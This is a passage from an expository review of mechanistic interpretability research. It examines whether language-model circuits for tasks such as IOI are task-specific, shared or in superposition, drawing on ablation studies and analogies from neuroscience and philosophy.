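The difference between GPT-2 Small and Pythia is evidence against the argument's conclusion. Franco and colleagues used the same kinds of prompts and the same method on both models, but the prompts grouped by name order in one and by wording in the other. A clustering algorithm's ability to find groups in almost any data doesn't explain this difference. Although the researchers chose which prompts to include, the models' own workings largely determined how the prompts grouped. The same was true when the researchers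 translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model. The prompts grouped first by name order and only then by language, although a researcher might have expected one family per language.

### Grouping the prompts first

For ordinary circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues similarly suggest grouping the prompts before averaging their scores. Methods like EAP-IG already calculate a score for every edge on every prompt. For each prompt, Rai and colleagues keep the edges that account for 99% of the total score and compress this list to 20 numbers. They then use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar lists, and they find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

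This works well when the prompts come from different tasks. A mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 Small split into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. Each group's circuit was highly faithful on its own task and almost useless on the other. When the researchers split the same prompts at random, every group contained both tasks and its circuit was faithful to both, so the circuits did not reveal the mixture.

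The results are weaker within a task. In the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts were in groups made up mostly of one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. In four of these pairs, different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants, while random splits produced some separation of this kind in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random splitting.

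The method still depends on the researcher's choices. The contrasting prompts and the task score affect the edge scores, and therefore the groups. The researcher also has to choose the number of groups. An automatic rule split the variants of a single task too finely, so Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of variants they had written, which nobody would know for an ordinary set of prompts. A group also need not correspond to a mechanism. Two of the seven groups in GPT-2 Small consisted of "Person X" prompts, but only one of the two groups' circuits was most faithful on such prompts.

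Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group and what to do about groups that nobody can describe. If such a group passed further tests, it would be interesting because the model would have a real division that matches no task a person would think to name.

### Mechanisms are always for something

Even if different choices often give different circuits, the boundaries may not come only from the researcher. Philosophers of biology have dealt with a similar problem. In *Rethinking Mechanistic Explanation*, Glennan (2002) defines a mechanism for a behaviour as a complex system whose interacting parts produce that behaviour. On this view, nobody can say what belongs to a mechanism without first saying what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that this idea, known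 as "Glennan's Law", is central to much of the field.

The kidney, for example, is part of both the mechanism that balances the body's water and salt and the mechanism that regulates blood pressure. A physiologist's interests determine which mechanism to study, but not whether the kidney contributes to it. Similarly, a researcher's interest in IOI doesn't determine whether an attention head contributes to it.

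*Beyond Patching* (2026) offers some evidence that circuits aren't just products of one procedure. Its method compares how important attention heads are across about a dozen tasks. Although it did not target IOI, it identified seven heads as specific to that task, and six of them belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found largely by hand. The paper's researchers still chose which tasks to compare.

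Researchers can also correct their choice of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the behaviour has to exist, and that scientists often redescribe what they are trying to explain as they learn how it works. A doctor who finds that one disease is really two with similar symptoms hasn't shown that diseases are inventions. Similarly, a researcher who learns that GPT-2 Small handles the two name orders differently can stop treating IOI as one task in that model.

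*Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver, 2009) argues that convention partly but unavoidably determines where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same type. IOI in GPT-2 Small illustrates the second problem. The model may have one mechanism for both name orders if we describe it as "detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name", but it has two if we describe it by the signals that reach the name mover. Both descriptions could be accurate, and the model itself doesn't determine how much detail to include.

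Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, also asks what makes one way of dividing a system better than another. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters when it is exposed to them. Textbooks explain this with channels in the cell membrane that open and let charged particles in, which opens more channels further along. But someone could divide the neuron into four chunks and say that the first changes the state of the second, and so on until the fourth releases the neurotransmitters. This second explanation is plainly bad, even though every causal step in it is true.

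Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons also meet the standards philosophers have proposed for good parts. Scientists can detect a quarter-neuron's properties with several kinds of instrument and can manipulate it to affect other things. It exists in healthy cells, and the properties that matter to the behaviour are about as stable as the behaviour itself. Her point is that some divisions are better than others, but the proposed standards don't explain why.

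The circuit for addition and entity binding is similar. It is faithful on its own mixture of prompts, and its edges do affect the model's answers, but it is a poor description of a single mechanism. Transfer tests can expose this because they check whether the same parts are needed across all the cases the researcher has grouped together, which faithfulness on the original prompts does not measure. However, a circuit might transfer perfectly and still consist of badly chosen parts, since even whole attention heads could be arbitrary fragments, like quarters of a neuron.

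### Which claims the argument damages

The argument hardly weakens the importance claim, because that claim is already about a particular task. The edges in the mixed circuit do matter for the prompts the researchers used. Anyone reporting such a result only has to state the prompts, the score and the ablation method.

The mechanism claim, "this circuit is how the model does IOI", assumes that the model does IOI in one way. Evidence from GPT-2 Small suggests that it doesn't, at least at the level of signals between heads. A narrower claim about one family of prompts can still be defended if the researcher has checked that the circuit transfers within that family and has shown what its parts do.

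The researcher's role in defining tasks most weakens the claim that per-task circuits match divisions in the model. The same procedure returns a faithful circuit for a real task, for half a task and for two unrelated tasks together. Finding a faithful circuit is therefore no evidence that the model has a division there, and a collection of such circuits may only reproduce the researchers' original list of tasks. But this doesn't prove that a model has no divisions of its own. The same prompts formed different families in GPT-2 Small and Pythia, and there would be no reason for that difference if all the boundaries came from the researcher.

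## Whether parts of a model are specific to tasks

Even a stable circuit for a well-chosen task may not be separate from the rest of the model, because its parts could serve every other task too. In the six-part model, ablating the capitals circuit also destroyed the answers about currencies and languages. Experiments on real models show a lot of this sharing, but the amount depends on the size of the parts and on whether researchers compare the parts or the connections between them.

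### An early case of sharing

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, hoped to find parts that are shared between tasks. They argued that if a model handled every task in its own way, having a circuit for each task would be no more useful to researchers than having the full model. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt lists three objects with their colors and then asks for the color of one. GPT-2 Small does poorly on Colored Objects, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium and first confirmed that it has an IOI circuit like the smaller model's.

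The two circuits have the same first and last steps. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated word, which is a name in IOI and an object in Colored Objects, and mover heads copy an answer to the output. In the middle step, IOI uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while Colored Objects uses "content gatherer" heads to pass on information about which object the question is about. Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 (78%) appear in both. This count covers only attention heads, so MLP blocks can't have inflated it.

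GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colors but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colors. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes.

Some of that improvement was guaranteed, because the researchers supplied the information about which colors were wrong. The negative mover head makes whatever it attends to less likely, and correcting it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads are more interesting because correcting them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, mostly through other heads that the researchers had not changed. With both corrections in place, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colors, and their contribution to the right answer roughly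 tripled, as the account of IOI predicted. Someone who had only the Colored Objects circuit could not have predicted this, because that circuit doesn't include the inhibition heads.

Comparing two similar tasks can't show how general the shared heads are, though. The model might use them only to copy one of several options from the prompt, or it might use them for almost everything. Merullo and colleagues point out that the published Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 Small has essentially no heads in common with the IOI circuit. This is evidence against the model using the shared heads for almost everything, but it is only one comparison.

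### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani tested the question more systematically, with tasks that have little in common:

- adding two-digit numbers
- Boolean logic, such as evaluating "true and (false or true)"
- IOI
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the color of an object described in the prompt
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions

They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they found one circuit per prompt for 1,000 prompts, with each circuit made up of the top-scoring 10% of parts. They kept the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits as the task's consensus circuit, then set that circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

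To test necessity, they compared the damage from ablating a task's circuit with the damage from ablating a matched random set of parts. To measure the specificity gap, they compared it with the average damage to the same task from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 points, the average of those five is 60 and the gap is 10 points.

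Li and Subramani ran everything with both whole components (234 to 1,188 per model) and single MLP neurons (roughly 230,000 to 350,000 per model). They used two discovery methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP changes how the gradient is calculated so that the total credit stays the same from one layer to the next.

| Parts and method | Share of a prompt's circuit inside the task circuit (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap in points (mean) |
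|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Components recur reliably from prompt to prompt, but under EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as ablating its own. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, whereas two random sets that each contain 10% of a model would overlap by about 0.05. In the Gemma models, the overlap between the Boolean logic and IOI circuits reached 1.00, meaning they were identical.

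In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belong to all six circuits. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which often receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Another attends to whatever the task is about: digits in addition, truth values in Boolean logic and names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels. All three look like general-purpose heads, but this is based only on where they attend, not on what they do with the information.

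Results from training also suggest that recurring components needn't have much to do with a particular skill. Li and Subramani followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through about 4 trillion tokens of training. The same components recurred most consistently in the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still close to guessing on most of the tasks.

### What ablating whole MLP blocks can show

The gap of 0.7 points is weaker evidence against task-specific parts than it looks. Every component circuit that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG contains more than half of the model's MLP blocks, by their counts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28. Setting that many blocks to zero would probably ruin performance on nearly any task, whatever else the circuit contained. If zeroing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to its minimum, the gap is zero even if each circuit also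 contains heads that only its own task uses.

The random control is also flawed here, because it should remove as many MLP blocks from outside the circuit as the circuit contains. That is impossible when a circuit contains more than half of the model's MLP blocks, so the necessity score of 0.56 can't measure exactly what it is meant to measure.

The RelP results suggest that MLP blocks hide some specificity. In the two Gemma models, RelP circuits contain at most half of the MLP blocks, and the average gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, most RelP circuits contain more than half of the MLP blocks, and the gaps range from −1.0 to 1.1 points. This pattern is only a hint, because it comes from just five models that also differ in other ways.

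Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with average values from each task's contrasting prompts instead of zeros. The component gaps were still only 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP, so the use of zeros doesn't explain the small gaps. But replacing a block's output with an average also erases everything the block has computed about the particular prompt, so this ablation is no more selective than the original.

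An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. Ablating the whole block can show that many tasks need something in it, and so that deleting it would impair more than one ability. It can't show whether those tasks need the same neurons or the same computation, so it doesn't explain why they share the block.

A fairer search for task-specific parts would ablate only the parts that tasks don't share. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the parts that both circuits contain from the parts that only one contains. They used a stricter circuit for this test, containing only parts that appear in the circuits of all 1,000 prompts. The test would work in the six-part model, because removing the currencies circuit from the capitals circuit leaves only c, and ablating c destroys capitals and nothing else.

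Only addition had circuit parts that were largely specific to it. Ablating the parts of its circuit that the other circuit lacked removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the supposedly exclusive parts hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. For three of the five, it had little effect even on the task itself.

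This is better evidence that most component circuits lack specific parts, but two features of the test make such parts harder to find. First, the strict circuit would leave out a head that a task needs on 95% of its prompts. Second, the test identifies exclusive parts by comparing a task with only one other task. A component that IOI shares with addition, CopyColors and both ARC sets still counts as exclusive when IOI is compared with Boolean logic, so removing it also harms the tasks that share it.

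### Neurons that matter to one task

With neurons, the gap of almost 30 points shows that ablating a task's own circuit usually does much more damage than ablating another's. Replacing zeros with averages made the gaps slightly larger, at 36.1 points for EAP-IG and 30.7 for RelP. The gap did shrink when Li and Subramani made the circuits bigger. With the top 30% of neurons instead of 10%, it was 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP. (In the one model where they tried sparse features, the gap was about the same as for neurons.)

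The averages hide large differences between tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating addition's own neurons removed all of its accuracy, and ablating the neurons for CopyColors or either ARC set removed 55–72% of theirs. Ablating another task's neurons removed 26–31% of accuracy on these four tasks. Boolean logic and IOI showed no gap between ablating their own neurons and ablating another task's. Across the models, ablating the IOI neurons left IOI accuracy unchanged, probably because the ablated parts were MLP neurons and most of the published explanation of IOI is about attention heads.

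Circuits for different tasks also differ greatly in size, and the specificity gap doesn't adjust for this. In Gemma 2 2B, the CopyColors circuit has almost 6,900 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 1,200. Some of its greater effect on CopyColors could come from removing more of the model. The ARC Challenge result is more convincing evidence of specificity, because that circuit has only 173 neurons, against an average of about 2,600 for the others, yet removing it damages performance on ARC Challenge more than removing the others does.

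Li and Subramani also report that neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlap, apart from those for the two ARC sets. This is weaker evidence of separate circuits than it seems, because the Jaccard index can't be high when one set is much larger than the other. Even if all 173 ARC Challenge neurons were in the CopyColors circuit, the index would be only 173 / 6,874, or 0.03. On average, another task's circuit contains 63 of the 173, compared with about two expected by chance. ARC Easy accounts for a good part of that average, but neurons still seem to be shared more than the Jaccard index indicates.

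The bigger problem is how few neurons are specific to a task. In a model with 240,000 neurons, a single prompt's circuit has 24,000. At the median rate of 3.9%, fewer than 1,000 of these belong to the task circuit, and the rest vary from prompt to prompt. So the neurons that recur can be important and fairly specific to a task, but they fall far short of describing how the model handles any one prompt.

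### The method can matter more than the task

The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. In this study, the similarity between two component circuits was therefore a better indicator of whether the same method had produced them than of whether they were for the same task.

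Each method seems to be biased toward certain components. EAP-IG gives high scores to MLP blocks, which make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. Such a bias would make a method's circuits for different tasks resemble one another even if the model did every task differently. Overlap between tasks therefore partly reflects the method, and any claim that the model uses the same components for two tasks needs to be checked with a second method.

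The result is again different for neurons. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.16 on average, while the average overlap between tasks was at most 0.12 in every model and setting. The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if the circuits reflected the task.

### Grammar and reasoning

A model might also have separate regions for broad kinds of task. Some neuroscientists believe the human brain has a language network that responds to sentences but not to arithmetic, music or computer code. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a similar separation in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks concerned the form of language, including subject–verb agreement and pluralizing invented words. The other five required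 reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation, and included IOI, Colored Objects, Greater-Than and naming capitals.

For each task, they ranked edges with EAP-IG and took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They then compared circuits by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness, which is the faithfulness score a circuit gets on a different task, with everything outside the circuit set to values from that task's contrasting prompts.

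| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both about language form | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both about reasoning or knowledge | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The circuits that shared the most edges were for tasks with nearly the same content. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and those for IOI, Colored Objects and an entity-tracking task had an average overlap of 0.27. When the researchers grouped tasks by overlap, some grammatical tasks were closer to reasoning tasks than to one another. This is evidence that the models lack a distinct language region, since such a region should have made the circuits for grammatical tasks share many edges with one another and few with the rest.

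Cross-task faithfulness somewhat supports the idea of two groups. All the median scores are low, but they are lowest between the groups, and sorting the tasks by these scores puts the five grammatical tasks together. The separation became clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole components, and with the individual numbers in each component's output, instead of edges.

Every circuit in this study contained every MLP block, so an experiment that ablated whole blocks would have found no specificity. But the median edge overlap between circuits was only 0.11, which means the circuits pass through the same blocks mostly by different connections. Hanna and colleagues also removed the edges that all the circuits shared. This cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only to 0.10.

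The low cross-task scores are consistent with the near-zero specificity gap. In the six-part model, the capitals circuit can't produce currency answers because it lacks d, so its cross-task faithfulness is zero. Ablating it still destroys the currency answers because this removes a and b, which the currency task also needs, so the specificity gap is zero too. Poor performance on other tasks shows that circuits differ somewhere, but they may still share nearly everything, since lacking a single part can be enough to make a circuit fail.

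### Heads that appear to serve only IOI

*Beyond Patching* makes the strongest claim for task-specific components. It labelled seven heads in GPT-2 Small as specific to IOI. Six of them also belong to the published IOI circuit: three S-inhibition heads, two name movers and a backup name mover. Seven heads picked at random from the model's 144 would include about one from that circuit.

The method is called spectral because it uses a standard technique for finding the main directions in a set of vectors. For each of 12 tasks, the researchers wrote 100 examples in five wordings each and calculated how a small change to each weight would affect performance. They averaged over the wordings to reduce effects that depend on phrasing. The method then finds the few directions in the weights that account for most of the remaining effect, and calculates how much each attention head or MLP weight matrix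 contributes to them. It labels a head as specific to a task if the head matters much more to that task than to any other and the directions involved don't align with those for other tasks. The method doesn't require contrasting prompts.

To test the labels, the researchers restricted the residual stream to the directions belonging to a chosen set of heads and measured how the logit difference changed compared with random sets of the same size. The IOI heads raised the logit difference on IOI by 0.67. Nine heads in the first three layers, which the method had labelled universal, raised it by 0.86 to 4.51 on all 12 tasks.

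For IOI, the paper's text reports seven heads and no effect on other tasks, but its table of results lists six heads and marks a significant fall of 0.53 on Colored Objects. This fall is consistent with the results in GPT-2 Medium, where the inhibition heads worked slightly against the right answer on Colored Objects until Merullo and colleagues corrected them. These heads may be active on both tasks but helpful on only one. GPT-2 Small is also bad at Colored Objects, and a head can look specific to IOI because the model hasn't learned to use it for anything similar.

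Other labels were less reliable. Two heads labelled as belonging to subject–verb agreement raised the three agreement tasks by 0.53 to 0.80, but raised two gendered-pronoun tasks by 0.95 and 2.20. In Pythia-160M, the two components labelled as specific to IOI had no effect on IOI. The labels also depend on several thresholds. In a sensitivity check that used a simpler grouping of the tasks, the default thresholds labelled none of GPT-2 Small's 168 units as task-specific.

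The test also never removes the IOI heads. It shows that the directions associated with them carry information that helps with IOI and not with the other tasks. Showing that the heads themselves are specific to IOI would require ablating them and finding that performance drops on IOI but not on the other 11 tasks.

### What would establish specificity

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they study brain damage. If a patient can no longer do A but can still do B, the damaged region may be specific to A, or A may just be harder and so fail first. The evidence that the region is specific to A is much stronger if another patient, with different damage, loses B and keeps A, a pattern called a double dissociation. The top row of this table shows what one would look like for two circuits, using invented losses of accuracy in percentage points.

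| Ablate A's circuit: loss on A, on B | Ablate B's circuit: loss on A, on B | Gap for A | Gap for B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 5 | 5, 60 | 55 | 55 | Each circuit has parts that only its own task needs |
| 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 0 | 0 | Both circuits contain something that both tasks need |
| 60, 5 | 60, 60 | 0 | 55 | B's circuit also contains something that A needs, or A is more fragile |

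The gap in the bottom row averages 27.5 points, about the same as Li and Subramani's average for neurons. A mixture of specific and unspecific circuits can produce an average of that size, so the full table of losses is more informative than the mean.

Even the top row would need some safeguards. The ablated sets should be about the same size, and small enough that the model still works on unrelated text. The model must be good at both tasks before ablation. The result should hold when the wording, discovery method or replacement value changes. If the claim is about a whole circuit rather than only some of its parts, the researcher should first separate out whatever all the tasks share and report it as shared.

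The choice of comparison tasks probably matters most. Specificity is relative to the other tasks in the experiment, and it is easy to find when those tasks are unrelated. The neurons for ARC Challenge look specific when compared with those for addition, but much less so when compared with those for ARC Easy, where the overlap is 0.35 to 0.56. Researchers who claim that some parts are specific to IOI should test this against other tasks that involve copying one of several names or words from the prompt, such as Colored Objects.

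Addition comes closest to meeting this standard. It was the only task in Li and Subramani's study for which both the component and neuron results pointed clearly to specific parts. But none of the other five tasks involved arithmetic, so those parts might be just as important for subtraction, or for any prompt that ends in a number.

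## Shared machinery or separate computations in the same place

Two tasks that depend on the same component may use the same operation in it, which is reuse, or different operations, which is superposition. In the six-part model, capitals, currencies and languages all reuse b, which retrieves what the model has stored about a country. If a researcher had used coarser parts and counted c (which produces capitals) and f (which closes quotation marks) as one, capitals and quotation marks would share a part but use different operations in it.

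Li and Subramani list both reuse and superposition as possible reasons why their component circuits overlap. Superposition, in the strict sense, means storing more features than there are dimensions, which makes the features interfere. But a component can also hold two operations when it has enough dimensions for both, and a circuit made of whole components looks the same in either case.

### Polysemantic parts

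A part is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as some neurons in InceptionV1 do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how training can produce such parts. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

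Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a fully active feature makes each of its two neighbours look active at a strength of cos 72°, or 0.31. The other two features appear at −0.81. The network's last step sets negative values to zero, and a small negative offset before that step can remove the 0.31 as well. This works as long as features are rarely active together. Larger networks can represent many more features this way, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

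Networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), separate circuits would need two neurons per feature, one for each sign, but the network shared its neurons among the features.

How much of this carries over to large language models is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in these models a hypothesis, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says it could prove to be a useful way of thinking rather than a true description.

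Two papers give more direct evidence that attention heads are polysemantic. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the output of GPT-2 Small's heads into features and examined the ten features most closely tied to each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. One head both copies digits and helps predict the random-looking strings at the ends of some web addresses, and an ablation experiment that didn't rely on the features confirmed this. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that both continues ordered sequences ("First", "Second") and completes acronyms. After "the First Limited Corporation", it could support either "Second" or "FLC".

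A head can contribute to two behaviours by performing the same operation, though. Induction heads, for example, may do the same thing when they continue a repeated sequence as when they help locate the repeated name in IOI. We therefore can't tell from the number of behaviours a head contributes to whether it holds several operations in superposition or reuses one.

### A component with two terms

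A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose a component multiplies its input by the weight matrix

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

where all four vectors have length 1. Each term measures how much of the input lies along its v and writes that amount in the direction of its u. For an input x, the output is u₁(v₁·x) + u₂(v₂·x). Task A supplies the input v₁, and task B supplies v₂.

If v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, v₁·v₂ = 0, so A's output is u₁ and B's is u₂. Ablating W breaks both tasks. Subtracting only u₁v₁ᵀ reduces A's output to zero and leaves B's unchanged, which shows that the tasks depend on different terms in W. A researcher who can only ablate the whole component would find that A and B share it but would miss this difference.

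If v₁·v₂ = 0.6, the two tasks interfere:

| | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|
| W intact | u₁ + 0.6u₂ | u₂ + 0.6u₁ |
| u₁v₁ᵀ subtracted | 0.6u₂ | u₂ |
| W ablated | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting A's term now shifts B's output by 0.6 along u₁. Whether this matters depends on how later parts of the model use the output. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are at right angles and B's score is the dot product of the output with some vector r:

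- If r = u₂, the score is 1 before and after, so the shift has no effect.
- If r = u₂ + 0.5u₁, the score falls from 1.3 to 1.
- If r = u₂ − u₁, the score *rises* from 0.4 to 1, because the interference had been hurting B.

A later neuron that responds only to values above 0.7 along u₁ would also be unaffected, since B's output never reached that level. The shift is most likely to cause an error when the right answer scores only slightly higher than the alternatives.

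Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found harmful interference in a one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. It rarely does much damage, because other contributions to the output usually outweigh it. Its effect is about a thousandth that of the most influential weights from "IN". Strong interference inside a model can therefore have little effect on what the model does.

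Suppose instead that tasks A and B reuse the same term, u₁v₁ᵀ. Both supply its input direction, v₁, but later parts of the model use its output direction, u₁, differently for each task. Subtracting the term then breaks both tasks. Because it has only one input direction and one output direction, it cannot be divided further to separate A from B.

In practice, nobody hands the researcher the two terms, and the same matrix can be split in other ways:

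W = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ

This is the same W, but when v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, each task now needs both terms, so subtracting either one damages both tasks. The tasks would appear to reuse the same machinery, although they only occupy the same component. The right boundaries may also extend beyond a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the weight pieces they identified in attention layers usually span several heads.

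### Does overlap shrink with finer parts?

The example suggests testing whether the overlap between two tasks shrinks as the parts get smaller. It should shrink if the tasks share a component because of superposition, and persist if they share it because of reuse. Suppose a component consists of ten pieces, and tasks A and B need four each. The overlap measured by components is 1 in every case. The overlap measured by pieces is 0 if the tasks have no pieces in common, 2/6 = 0.33 if they have two in common, and 4/4 = 1 if they need the same four.

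In Li and Subramani's study, the overlap between tasks was much lower among neurons than among components. Superposition predicts this, but there are two other possible explanations.

The first is that neuron circuits vary so much from prompt to prompt. Suppose two tasks, A and B, use exactly the same operation, which a pool of 1,000 neurons carries out, and each prompt draws on a different 300 of them. A typical neuron then appears in 30% of the prompts' circuits. Li and Subramani's task circuits include only neurons that appear in at least half, so both circuits would be empty even though the tasks share the whole operation. The cutoff could also exaggerate small differences, since a neuron that appears in 52% of A's prompts and 48% of B's would be included only in A's circuit. Many real neurons seem to be close to the cutoff. When Li and Subramani required neurons to appear in three-quarters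 of the prompts instead of half, the share of a prompt's circuit inside the task circuit fell from about 4% to less than 2%.

A useful control would be to compare the circuits of single prompts. If two addition prompts share no more neurons than an addition prompt and an IOI prompt do, low overlap between the tasks is no evidence that they use different operations.

The second reason is that dividing a model into small parts can split a single operation. A head that copies whatever token it attends to must handle tens of thousands of tokens. If we divided that head into one piece per token, a task about names and a task about colors would show no overlap, even though the head follows the same rule in both. The test therefore works only if the parts are at least as large as the operations, and nobody knows the size of the operations in advance.

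Some of the fall in overlap is probably real. Ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, which would be surprising if the neuron circuits were arbitrary samples from one shared pool. Any overlap that persists would also be hard to interpret, because a badly chosen division can make separate operations look shared, as in the second way of splitting W.

Checking what the shared part does in each task is more informative than measuring overlap. Merullo and colleagues did this for IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. The shared mover heads attend to names in IOI and to color words in Colored Objects, and in both tasks they make the word they attend to more likely, although the most important head differs. This shared behavior, together with the successful repair of the Colored Objects circuit, is better evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap alone.

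Even this kind of check can mislead if the tasks have the same answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that a task with symbols and one in ordinary language shared some attention heads, but both tasks required a yes-or-no answer. The shared heads might weigh evidence in both tasks, or only help produce the "yes" or "no".

Some cases of sharing involve both reuse and superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, imagine two features in superposition that share one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative. If the model has to double both, it can reuse a single weight of 2.

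### Why a general model might need reuse

Sharing computation across tasks may be part of what makes a language model useful. A model with a separate circuit for every task would have to learn each circuit from that task's own examples, and it would have nothing to apply to a task that wasn't in its training data. Sharkey and colleagues call it a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that generalization comes from shared computation.

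Induction is the clearest example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that induction heads can work on text unlike anything in the training data, because they rely on what came earlier in the prompt rather than on memorized patterns of which tokens tend to go together. They can continue a repeated sequence, whether it is a list of names, a line of code or a random string.

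Ablation shows that performance can depend heavily on this operation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose patterns they had to learn from the prompt. Setting all the induction heads to zero reduced accuracy to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

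This is a good argument that models reuse some operations, but it doesn't show that any particular overlap is reuse. All six of Li and Subramani's circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share certain MLP blocks, and each of those blocks could contain a general operation that every task needs, thousands of specialized ones, or both.

### Neural reuse in the brain

In a similar debate in neuroscience, Anderson (2010) argued in *Neural reuse* that brains commonly put existing circuits to new purposes without losing the old ones. He distinguished a circuit's "working", the fixed computation it performs, from its many "uses". An induction head fits this description well. Its working would be to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its uses would include continuing a list and locating the repeated name in IOI.

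Anderson's evidence included a review of 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in 11 domains, such as vision, language, emotion and mathematics. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the 11 domains. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, then measured how much the domains overlapped in their active regions and in the pairs of regions that tended to be active together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.60 for regions but only 0.09 for pairs. Random networks of the same size would have scored 0.50 and 0.14. They concluded that different abilities combine many of the same regions in different ways.

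The pattern resembles the one in language models, where circuits pass through the same MLP blocks but share few edges. However, superposition would also produce this pattern. If a region contained two unrelated circuits, each connected to different regions, the region would be active in both tasks but its connections would differ between them.

Anderson cited Broca's area, a brain region long associated with language, as an example of reuse because it is also active during many tasks that involve movement and mental imagery. But *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area* (2012) examined the region in individual people and found that one part responds selectively to language while a neighbouring part responds to many kinds of mental effort, so at least some of the apparent sharing disappeared at a finer scale.

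Anderson partly addressed this by dividing the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions, and he still found the same general pattern. But his later analysis with Penner-Wilger found that small regions were active in an average of five task areas, compared with nine for large ones. Some of that drop is expected because fewer experiments activate a small region. Even a small region also contains a huge number of neurons. Like the circuit studies, the brain studies can therefore show that sharing decreases as the parts get smaller, but not how much would remain if the parts were the right ones.

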